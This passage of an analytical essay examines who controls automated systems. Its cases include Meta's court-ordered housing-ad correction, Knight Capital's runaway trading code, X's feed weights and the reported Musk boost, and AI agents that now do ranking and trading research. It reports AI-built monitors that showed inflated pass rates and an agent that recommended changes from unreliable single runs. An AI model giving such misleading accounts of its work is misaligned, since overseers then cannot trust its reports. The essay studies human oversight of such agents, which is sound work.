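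Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 trials without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. The researchers did not know the true mix of possible viewers, so they estimated it from the average of the ads that had VRS on. This assumes that VRS was aiming at the right mix, which biases the comparison in the system's favour. The raw figures don't depend on this estimate. A hair product ad reached an audience that was 60 to 65% Black without VRS and 43 to 44% Black with it.

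With VRS on, the same budget reached about 10% fewer people, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more, but the target measures neither. In four of six trials with the hair ad, both groups being compared saw it less, so the audience became more even partly by shrinking. The target also counts showings, not people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex. A budget-splitting method that Imana and colleagues tried reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost, which suggests that the reduced reach and higher cost come from Meta's design and not from fairness itself.

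Steering by feedback gives a company control over the quantity it measures, and the settlement determined which quantity Meta measured. This limited what Meta controlled, and would have done so even if its engineers had understood their models perfectly.

### Who made Meta correct it

Journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics had documented the skew, but the order came from the government. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the US housing department opened a complaint on its own initiative, investigated, and charged Meta with discrimination. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022, and the court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid the legal maximum penalty of $115,054, about as much as it took in every 20 seconds in early 2025. Meta changed its behaviour because it had to build a system, meet numerical targets and submit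 to review, and the penalty can hardly have played a part.

After settling with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, Meta changed its tools for choosing audiences, but an outside audit still found demographic bias in them. That remedy therefore failed the test of control used earlier. Meta had a working remedy about half a year after the court approved the second settlement. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents it as a step towards fairness in advertising, and Meta has since extended the system to job and credit ads without being ordered to.

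The voluntary version is weaker. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, 55 to 60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result with no correction. They ran only three trials of each kind, all with one ad. But Meta says it uses the same software framework in all three areas, and the main difference the researchers could identify is that a court enforced a target in only one of them.

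The Justice Department announced in 2023 that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. That oversight has ended unless the parties extended it. Anyone who wants to know whether Meta still corrects its housing ads as strictly as before has to trust the company or buy test ads, as Imana and colleagues did.

### Knight Capital and the stop button

Experiments help only if the damage is slow enough to measure and small enough to reverse. Neither was true of Knight Capital's trading failure in August 2012, which involved no machine learning. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. On that server, a setting meant to switch on the new code instead switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. The old function no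 longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made over four million trades in 45 minutes.

Any of Knight's programmers could have read the faulty code, but they didn't find it in time. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error, but nobody treated them as warnings. The engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code, which they suspected was at fault, from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers began to run the old function too.

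A simple limit would have helped Knight more than an explanation. The firm ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it held and about $3.15 billion in shares it owed, which built up at an average of about $2.5 million a second. It had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but had not connected the limit to anything that stopped orders. At the average rate, a working limit would have halted the program within about a second.

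The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. European firms must also have the kill switch described earlier, but it cannot reverse trades that have already gone through. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have held over a billion dollars of unwanted positions.

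The Knight case weakens the argument that learning is what takes control from designers. Speed and missing limits were enough to ruin the firm. Designers can lose control of a program that follows written rules if it acts faster than they can diagnose it. A fixed limit can contain a learned program even when nobody understands its strategy. That lack of understanding would add to the danger mainly after the program is halted, when the firm has to decide whether it is safe to restart.

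### Effects that no test measures

Slow or scattered harm is difficult for a different reason, because it may never prompt anyone to shut the system down. Suppose a change to a feed raises the number of users who lose money to a scam each week from 10 to 11 in 100,000. By the formula above, a platform would need about 16 million users in each group to detect this reliably. A smaller platform would see no significant difference and release the change.

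Small losses also add up. Rydberg gives the example of changes that each lower an unwatched measure by 0.2%. Each change would pass its test, but a hundred of them would lower the measure by 18%. Spotify requires every experiment to monitor certain measures that must not get worse, but somebody has to think of those measures first. Some effects also appear only when a change reaches everybody. Publishers had little reason to rewrite their posts for a small test group, but they rewrote them after Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

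Harm may also build up over years, while most tests last weeks. In August 2026, Meta settled with 29 states that had accused it of harming children and getting them addicted to its platforms. It will pay up to $17.1 billion and make major changes to Facebook and Instagram (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). A settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, but here too, the pressure to correct the product came from governments rather than an experiment.

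### Switching off the feed

The best evidence on whether switching a system off undoes its effects comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. This was either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. X took no part in the study, which 4,965 people finished.

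Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, so for them the experiment tested switching the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, so for them it tested switching the algorithm off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who did not.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
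| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative about Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second column is. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

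Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those users still follow the activists after the algorithm is turned off, so going back to the old feed would not have restored the posts they saw before. In the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for users whom the experiment had moved to the algorithmic feed than for those who had never switched.

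However, nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The two columns describe different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they did not measure. The effects of switching the algorithm on also come from about 1,200 people on one platform during one summer.

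If the explanation is right, a company that tested its feed algorithm by switching it off for a random group of users would find no effect on political opinion, and could wrongly conclude, in good faith, that there was none. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, conducted with Meta during the 2020 election, used that method and found none. To detect such an effect, a platform would have to decide before the effect occurred to keep some new users off the algorithm from the day they joined, and to ask both them and other new users about their opinions as well as counting their clicks.

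## Who decides what the X feed shows

X's feed can be used to test both arguments. Elon Musk owns the company and personally intervenes in the feed, which is consistent with control passing to a few people. But the feed also depends on a learned model whose forecasts no engineer writes, as one would expect if control passes to nobody. X has published much of the feed's code, so outsiders can check more of how it works than they can with Meta's ad system or a trading firm's models.

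### Weights and predictions

When someone opens For You, X's default feed, software gathers a pool of posts, about 1,500 in the 2023 version, and puts them in order. For each post, a learned model predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities times their ranking weights:

S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is its weight. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed, apart from some later adjustments. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call the predictions a forecasting task and the weights "a judgment made by the platform". In the weights published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes.

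Suppose the model gives post A, a photo of a sunset, a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It gives post B, a rude remark about cyclists, a 3% chance of each.

| | Post A | Post B | Higher in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply counts the same as a like | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 | A |
| A reply counts 27 times as much | 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 | 0.03 + 0.81 = 0.84 | B |
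| Same weights, but retraining cuts B's chance of a reply to 0.8% | 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 | 0.03 + 0.216 = 0.246 | A |

A person moved B to the top by changing a weight. Retraining then moved it back down without anyone changing a setting. Engineers started the retraining but did not choose its effect on B.

The order depends on both the reply weight and the model's predictions. With the original predictions, B stays on top at any reply weight above 3.5 likes, so an executive could cut the weight from 27 to 4 without changing the order. With the weight at 27, B stays on top as long as its predicted chance of a reply is above about 1.3%. Changing the reply weight affects every post on X in a direction that anyone can work out beforehand, while retraining the model raises some posts and lowers others for reasons that perhaps nobody can explain.

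### February 2023

In February 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, Musk's post about the Super Bowl got about 9.1 million views, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk flew back to the office that night to demand answers. His deputies told the engineers they would all lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem.

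About 80 people worked on the change. By Monday afternoon they had multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted them from the filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. At that multiple, the model's forecast hardly matters, because a post that scored 0.01 would score 10, about twelve times post B's highest score. Users opened the app to find a dozen or more of Musk's posts and replies. After an uproar, the company lowered the multiplier but kept some boost.

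The engineers never settled why Musk's posts had done badly. One possible reason was that many people had blocked or muted him. But Twitter's system normally promoted accounts whose posts did well, and by some internal estimates his posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. One of the company's two remaining principal engineers had suggested that people were losing interest in Musk, and Musk had fired him. An owner needs to know what is happening to control a system, and one who punishes people for unwelcome findings will hear fewer of them.

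If this account is right, both arguments are partly correct about that weekend. The staff could not fully explain the ranking system, but the owner still got what he asked for within a day because the engineers could bypass the model without understanding it. His control was crude, though. The boost could put a post in front of people, but views still varied widely, and two consecutive posts that week got 118.4 million and 49.9 million.

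Musk called Platformer's article "bogus" and blamed an employee who was leaving for Google, according to *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023). He said that six months of data on his likes and views showed no boost above normal levels, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as main posts. Platformer's reporters stood by their story.

Some outside evidence supports the reporters. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) reports that Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, collected data through Twitter's public interface and found that Musk's views rose by 737% in the hours of the reported change. This doesn't rule out Musk's explanation, since a bug that made all his replies prominent could also have raised his views. The reporters' documents and the detail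 of their account make the multiplier more likely.

### Weights of zero

The following month, Twitter published part of its ranking code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that no major platform had published its engagement formula before, but that the code left important questions open, such as how much reach a paid subscription bought. Critics quoted in Robison's (2023) *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* complained that the code came without the data needed to understand it.

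X updated that code in September 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the new version, a public repository of about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, setting aside code that was no longer used. Otherwise, they would have reported 36 settings as missing when those settings belonged to abandoned parts of the 2023 system.

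Tracing the code led to 13 places where the running code needed something that X had not released, such as a model, a list or a setting. The missing pieces included the ranking weights. The code contains 30, and X had published all of them as 0.0. With those values, every post would score zero, so X must set the real ones elsewhere. An outsider could see that the formula included replies, but not whether a reply counted as much as 27 likes or half a like.

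Bekavac and Mayer also found that X had moved a choice once visible in its code into its ranking model. In 2023 the software multiplied the scores of authors with the paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone could read those numbers and object to them. By 2025 the software no longer used these boosts, but it gave the ranking model each author's verified status as an input. The model may have learned to raise verified authors' scores, lower them or leave them unchanged.

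X's engineers may not know which, either. But they could find out by scoring the same posts with the status on and then off, and they could remove the input if they disliked the result. An outsider without the model can do neither, so in this case opacity limits the public more than the designers.

The 2025 code also adds Grok, a large language model that can give each post labels such as spam, violence, adult content, low quality and "slop". Filters can then remove posts with some of these labels. Bekavac and Mayer found no definitions of the labels in the release. This resembles Justice Barrett's example of an owner who asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts.

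Grok may have less control over the X feed than it appears to. X must give Grok some instructions. X hasn't published them, but they could define spam in great detail. The filters are also switched off in the published code, and nobody outside X can tell whether they are on in the real system.

Grok also labels posts by political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for tracking, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. But the code can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user saw.

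### The rewritten system

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, x-algorithm. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, describes it on GitHub as the algorithm "powering the For You feed on X". Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, so the 13 missing pieces they identified are gaps in the older release.

X (2026) wrote in its notes to the May update of the new repository that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is information that engineers decide to calculate for a model, such as how often a user replies to a certain author. A heuristic is a rule of thumb written by a person. The new model, adapted from Grok, instead takes a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared, and training determines how it uses that record.

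The model therefore now makes many small choices that engineers used to make. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, considers the new code less transparent than it seems. He argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that a reader of the earlier code could see preferences for Musk's posts directly, whereas biases are now inside the trained model.

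X's claim is mainly about how the system makes its predictions, and the same notes list many rules that people wrote. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing words the user has muted. Another step lowers the score of an author who appears repeatedly, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The system also still uses the weighted sum.

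The January release left out the weights, the training data and the advertising code, according to PPC Land (2026), and X's documentation described the code only as "representative" of the model it used internally. In May X added a miniature trained model that outsiders could run. X released the weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries a TechCrunch report, states that the release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger.

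*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the August code with the help of AI, gives these values:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Each second spent viewing | 0.004 |
| Report | −234 |

Li and Gao also report a weight of 5 for a reply, so a reply is now worth 10 likes instead of 27. Social Media Today, summarising a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, puts the weight for copying a link at about 20. With the new weights, B would still beat A in the cyclist example before the retraining, by 0.33 to 0.20.

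The software multiplies the weights by predicted probabilities, not by counts of what people have done. People were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. But a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user will report a post does lower its score by 0.234 points, more than a 40% chance of a like would raise it.

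After calculating the sum, the software applies more rules. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. A post by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around fifteenth place. A filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazilian electoral law, so a legislature also partly decides what the feed shows.

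### Angry replies

The reply weight may have had an effect that people at X say they did not want. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of feeds collected from 715 American users in September and October 2024. The accounts users followed tended to post things in line with the users' stated values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that went against those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of what users did, yet they seemed to have an outsized effect on what the feed showed next. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch.

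Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, then supported the explanation. "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor," he wrote, adding that the company had known that angry replies brought people more of the same. In July, while he still had the job, he had said that the algorithm lacked data on which users follow each other. *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes him as saying that this made replies feel "more like a battleground". X added the data, as *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) also reports.

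Raising the reply weight for friends can push down angry posts by strangers, because both are ranked in the same feed. Suppose a stranger's angry post has a 1% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. At the August weights it scores 0.255, which the discount for accounts the user does not follow cuts to 0.19. A friend's post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.15, so it appears lower. X raised the reply weight for original posts by mutual follows from 5 to 20. The friend's post now scores 0.45 and appears above the stranger's.

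Bier called this a "15x boost" and said it had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Going from 5 to 20 is a fourfold increase, so "15x" was probably a loose reference to the added 15. He did not say how the company measured ragebait.

If he is right about the result, people at X found an unwanted effect, had a remedy and used it, which counts as control after a delay. He did not say when the company first knew, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. The model and the weight both contributed to the problem. The model learned from a particular user's behaviour that she replies to things that infuriate her, and the weight that people had chosen for replies then raised the ranking of such posts in her feed.

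Other effects may be harder to correct by changing the weights. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm, ran it on posts from the 2024 American election and varied the scoring weights. Posts that linked to unreliable sources got 33% of their engagement from replies, against 46.4% for posts that linked to reliable ones. Changing the weights did little to reduce unreliable sources' exposure advantage, and sometimes increased it. This is because, under any set of weights, a post can make up for a lack of replies with enough likes and reposts.

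In the simulation, a different formula did help control the spread of unreliable posts by holding back a post's score until the model predicted enough replies and quotes. An executive who only adjusts the weights may therefore fail to control that spread, but she could succeed by replacing the weighted sum. Li and Gao do not report that X has tried this on its real feed.

Musk changed the direction of X's recommendations again in October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes the two changes as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long users view a post and whether they finish reading it, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) calls the effect on feeds uncertain. Under the August weights, 125 seconds of predicted viewing count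 as much as a like predicted with certainty. Better predictions of reading time would probably change the order of posts only slightly unless someone also raised the weight on viewing time.

### What outsiders cannot establish

People at X and the ranking model make different decisions about the same post, and outsiders can check some of them better than others.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | What outsiders can check |
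|---|---|---|
| How much a reply counts compared with a like | People at X | The weights published in August 2026, if X uses them |
| How likely this user is to reply to this post | The ranking model | Little, without X's records of its users |
| Which posts are spam | Learned classifiers, under instructions from people at X | Whether a post got a label, but not always why |
| Whether one account gets special treatment | Musk, and the engineers he instructs | Only the account's reach, measured from outside |

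The largest gap is whether X uses what it has published. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a company runs. Someone could put a multiplier like the one in February 2023 into a setting outside the repository, where readers of the public code would not find it. In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Reviewers would have to repeat this check, since Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The older repository has had two substantial updates since its release.

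Measuring the feed from outside X has become harder too. Graham could track Musk's view counts in 2023 because Twitter still gave researchers free access to its data, though it was about to end that access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. The act also lets approved researchers request unpublished data from platforms, and Bekavac and Mayer list what researchers should request from X, including Grok's instructions and the production settings.

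X now offers a little of this information to users who have posted at least ten times in a month. They can download a file showing whether X's systems put labels on their account or posts. The file doesn't show what would have happened to a post without its label.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much of an effect comes from people and how much from the model. The 2023 experiment on X's feed found that the algorithm promoted conservative activists, but a weight, the boost for paying subscribers, the model's predictions or the users' own behaviour could each have contributed. X could separate these causes by changing one at a time for a random group of users. The published code does not show whether X has done so.

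## When the engineers' own work is automated

Engineers had to devise, build and test most of the remedies described so far, including Facebook's zero weight for the angry emoji and Meta's correction of its housing ads. Companies have begun to give that kind of work to AI agents. If control over automated systems has passed to small engineering teams, they may hold it only until software can do their jobs.

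### Meta's agents for ad ranking

A large ad system contains dozens of ranking models, each for a particular kind of ad, response or place in the app. To improve one, an engineer thinks of a change, codes it, trains the altered model, checks whether it did better and writes a launch proposal. In March 2026 Meta described its Ranking Engineer Agent, which carries out most of these steps. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), all at Meta, gave a more detailed account in September in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*. About half of them are also credited in the March announcement, so the two accounts probably describe the same system or closely related ones.

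| Step | What the agent does | What an engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Reads the model's settings, recent results and past experiments, and suggests a few changes with reasons | Approves one or substitutes another |
| Plan | Ranks the changes, estimates the computing cost and orders the training runs | Confirms the experiments and the budget |
| Training runs | Edits a copy of the code, tests it, starts the training, and repairs or repeats failed runs | Steps in if the agent cannot recover a run |
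| Analysis | Compares the results with the current model, breaks them down by type of user and ad, and repeats runs that vary too much | Confirms the results and the statistics |
| Proposal | Writes up the design, the results and a recommendation | Revises it and sends it to the usual review |

Training can take days, so the agent shuts down, and a background system restarts it when the run ends. The agent first tests each idea alone, then combines the promising ones, and uses the rest of the approved budget on the best. It records the outcome in a library that it reads in later sessions. Its strongest results came from recognising that a change that had worked on one model would probably work on a similar one.

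### What the figures show

In the first rollout, three engineers produced launch proposals for eight models. Meta says such work used to take two engineers per model, so eight models would have needed 16. Early users also went from one proposal to five in the same time. But early users are seldom typical, and these results are for proposals, not launches. Gao and colleagues found the largest gains on models that had rarely had a senior engineer's attention, so some of this work is new and wasn't taken from anyone.

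Meta also reports that the agent doubled average accuracy across six models, but doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. The models are very unlikely to have become twice as accurate, since the best result in the September paper is a 2.56% cut in one experimental model's prediction error.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the agent could handle basic operations, such as answering a question about a model's training settings or changing them. A general-purpose language model scored 8%, an agent with machine-learning tools but no knowledge of Meta's ad models scored 16%, and the specialised agent scored 68%. It correctly answered every question about changing a job's settings. The test does not measure whether the agent has good ideas.

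The specialised agent did better because it had a library of procedures for working with these particular models. Engineers presumably used to carry much of that knowledge in their heads. Writing it down lets each engineer cover more models and also makes engineers easier to replace.

The agent's proposals passed human review much more often than proposals prepared in older ways, but the paper gives no rates. The comparison covers only proposals that had a statistically significant result on past data and that reviewers accepted without asking for changes. Reviewers praised the agent's statistics, clear record of what had not worked, and breakdown of results by segment. These are good reasons to trust a proposal, but they are also qualities of a well-written document. Robeco's *Where the AI edge really lies* (2026), written for professional investors, warns that a polished memo can create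 more misplaced confidence than a clumsy one.

### What would show real review

Meta's engineers keep the formal authority to refuse a proposal, but the agent gains some real authority by selecting the options. If 40 changes to a model are possible and the agent presents three, the engineer chooses among those three, but the agent has already ruled out the other 37. She can substitute her own idea, but only if she still knows the model well enough to have one.

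For now she probably has time to check. If she used to make one proposal every four weeks and now handles five in that time, each gets four working days. Writing code and looking after training runs took up much of the old four weeks, so four days could be enough for a careful review. If she had to handle 50 in four weeks, each would get about three hours.

The refusal rate, the number of errors caught and the time spent on each proposal would show how real the review is, but Meta has not published any of them. The refusal rate alone would not be enough. Suppose two teams each receive 200 proposals, 20 of them seriously flawed, and each team refuses 20. One team catches 18 of the flawed proposals, while the other refuses more or less at random and catches about two. A company could tell these teams apart by planting flawed proposals and counting how many each team catches.

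The September paper contains some indirect evidence. The agent's candidates mostly passed review in two families of techniques and had mixed results in the other three. But candidates passed by clearing a statistical bar, which software can apply. Gao and colleagues also report that the agent sometimes called functions that did not exist and sometimes recommended a change after a single training run when the results varied too much to trust one run. Automatic checks caught the calls to missing functions, and a rule that repeats variable runs reduced the other mistake.

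### Approving software that one cannot write

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a case in which the person in charge, unlike the reviewers at Meta, could not do the work herself. She ran a software platform that handled tasks such as scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice, and she had no formal training in software engineering. One AI agent wrote the code and others reviewed it. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and checked her account against six months of project records.

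She approved the plan for each feature, tried the result on a private copy of the platform, and decided whether it went live, but she did not try to read all the code. She also decided which lessons the agents could store for later sessions, and the agents had no access to live data. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she exercised control mainly where the agents' output became permanent or took effect in the real world.

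This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended, but badly for hidden properties. Several monitors checked whether steps in the backup process had occurred, but not whether a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A separate report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 100 checks should run, ten never start and 88 pass, it would show 98% instead of 88%. In the worst incident, a monitor classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the business.

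"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She began recreating a known failure on purpose to see whether the test would catch it, much as a company could plant flawed proposals. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with published security standards and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. That does not establish that the platform was secure, and one operator's experience cannot show that her method would work elsewhere. She was also describing a system she had helped to create.

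Nobody can tell whether a ranking model is good by looking at it, so it is more like the backup than the web page. But ad engineers have an advantage she lacked, because they can run online experiments. These measure what users do and don't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

### Where Google and NetEase place the gate

Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), who work at the Chinese company NetEase, describe in *AutoLR* how agents there improve the recommendations in an app for gamers. The agents propose changes, write the code and test the altered models on past data. Engineers set the objectives and limits, choose which candidates to try on users, and decide whether to launch them fully. The company's logs contain 1,586 completed evaluations by the agents, and nine launch reviews reported gains among real users.

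If a change beat a fixed threshold in a single run, the system made it permanent before any engineer saw it, and later changes had to improve on the altered model. Suppose the agents try 1,000 changes that do nothing, and each has a 4% chance of passing by luck. The system's records will show about 40 improvements in a row, none of them real. Zhang and colleagues call this the KEEP ratchet. The system kept 3.8% of changes in one feed and 5.0% in the other, and nobody knows how many were flukes. The software had an option to require a larger gain when results varied a lot between runs, but it was switched off. Experiments on users limit the harm, because luck on old data does not carry over to those experiments.

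Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that engineers using YouTube's agents need only supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The agents choose which candidates to test on users and when to stop a test.

| Decision | Meta | NetEase | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to try | Agent suggests, engineer approves | Agents | Agents, from an engineer's initial idea |
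| What to test on users | People, after review | Engineers | Agents |
| What to launch fully | People | People | People |

The YouTube agents run around 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when people ran them, and the experiments take no engineers' time. The agents' improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' conventional launches on a site-wide measure. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

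One of YouTube's agents also rewrites the reward, the ranking model's objective, which is one of the five choices that people kept in the pipelines described at the start. The agent searched user logs for patterns and added a factor for whether a person is actively engaging with the site. Engineers still choose the business measures they use to judge the result and set limits on others, so they still set the goal, but at a higher level. They can also read the agent's changes, typically about ten lines of code in a thousand-line definition, whereas no one can read what the model then learns. But a reviewer who looks only at the final metrics doesn't need to read those changes.

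### Man Group's trading models

Man Group, an asset manager that once shelved models it found too opaque, now uses AI agents to invent trading models. The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth* transcribes a July 2026 podcast interview with Man Group's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, and its head of data and AI, Tushara Fernando. The agents read academic papers and datasets, form an idea, write the code and test it on past prices, and other agents assess the result. Collier said that 15 or 20 models had completed the whole process and won approval from a human investment committee, but not how many the committee had refused. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* had earlier reported several dozen approved signals. That count may be higher because one model can combine several signals.

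Collier said the firm never wants to be unable to explain a trade. Its agents therefore write the economic rationale in plain English before they write any code. AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT* quotes the portfolio manager Ziang Fang as saying that neither people nor AI may reverse a hypothesis after seeing the test results. This rule stops an agent from inventing a reason for a pattern it found by accident, but overfitting remains a danger when an agent tests thousands of sensible-sounding ideas. The hedge fund managers who turned down their team's best model did so because they had no explanation for it. An agent that always supplies an explanation removes that reason for refusing, even if the explanation is false.

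Accounts of how closely people check the work differ in emphasis. Fang said that people review every step and developers read the code line by line. Fernando said the firm wants to hire people who are happy not to be "in the weeds or in the loop" and will instead oversee the whole process. In October Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned against "cognitive surrender", in which staff depend too heavily on what AI produces, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*.

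Some staff protect their position by keeping part of their method to themselves. Collier said that discretionary investors, who pick trades by their own judgement, are open about 90% of their process but reluctant to discuss the other 10%, which they see as their personal value. Their reluctance is reasonable, because sharing that 10% would give away some of their real authority.

### More reach or less understanding

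Automation can let skilled people do more without taking over their judgement. Giuseppe Paleologo, head of quant research at the hedge fund Balyasny, had tried for years to model crowding, which happens when many funds hold the same shares and cannot all sell at once. An OpenAI model helped him reach a solution, set out in a 35-page report, but he had to tell the model that crowding was a problem and describe what a solution would look like (Davies, 2026, *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job*). Trading agents also still cover only part of the work. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Guo, 2026), a survey of such systems, found that they concentrate on discovering signals and that few also handle portfolios, execution and risk.

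Paleologo could judge the answer because he had spent years on the problem, but someone who starts work today may never get that experience. Ferris and Bonilla cite a study in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent. Ferris and Bonilla also cite a programmer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 200 lines an hour, reading 10,000 lines would take 50 hours.

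The evidence so far fits the view that automation lets engineers do more better than the view that it leaves them approving work they haven't really examined, at least at Meta, where three engineers for eight models still have time to think. But almost all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems, and the current division of work between engineers and machines does not look stable. NetEase wants to extend automation to online experiments and launches. Gao and colleagues want their agent to help design new kinds of model, with the engineer as "architect-in-chief".

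Understanding automated work matters more when feedback on it is slow. An ad engineer can use online experiments to correct a change she does not understand, but a committee that approves a trading model may wait months before it can tell a bad model from bad luck, so it depends more on somebody having understood the idea.

Engineers have had authority over these systems largely because they knew how the systems worked, and that knowledge is moving into the agents' libraries. They had less say over the goals, at least at Meta, where executives set the fraud targets. An engineer who only checks agents' proposals against somebody else's metrics has little authority left. The company would still need her to know enough to notice when a metric was wrong.

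## Disempowerment, concentration of power, or both

An engineer who loses her say over a ranking model may lose it to her manager or to the software. The two losses look alike to her, but they differ a great deal for other people. They can try to persuade, sue or replace a manager, but if no person makes the decisions, they can complain only to whoever can still switch the model off.

### Two quantities

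Losing control to the manager concentrates power, leaving fewer people with more of the influence that humans have over outcomes. Losing it to the software is disempowerment, because humans as a whole then have less influence. Distinguishing the two requires asking how much outcomes depend on human choices and, separately, how people share that influence.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people work in an industry where their choices determine 90% of what happens, with each person having an equal share, and accidents and machines determine the other 10%. The industry then automates.

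| | Total human influence | People who share it | Each person's part | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.00009 | |
| Pure concentration | 0.9 | 20 | 0.045 | 500 times as much |
| Pure disempowerment | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.00002 | About a fifth |
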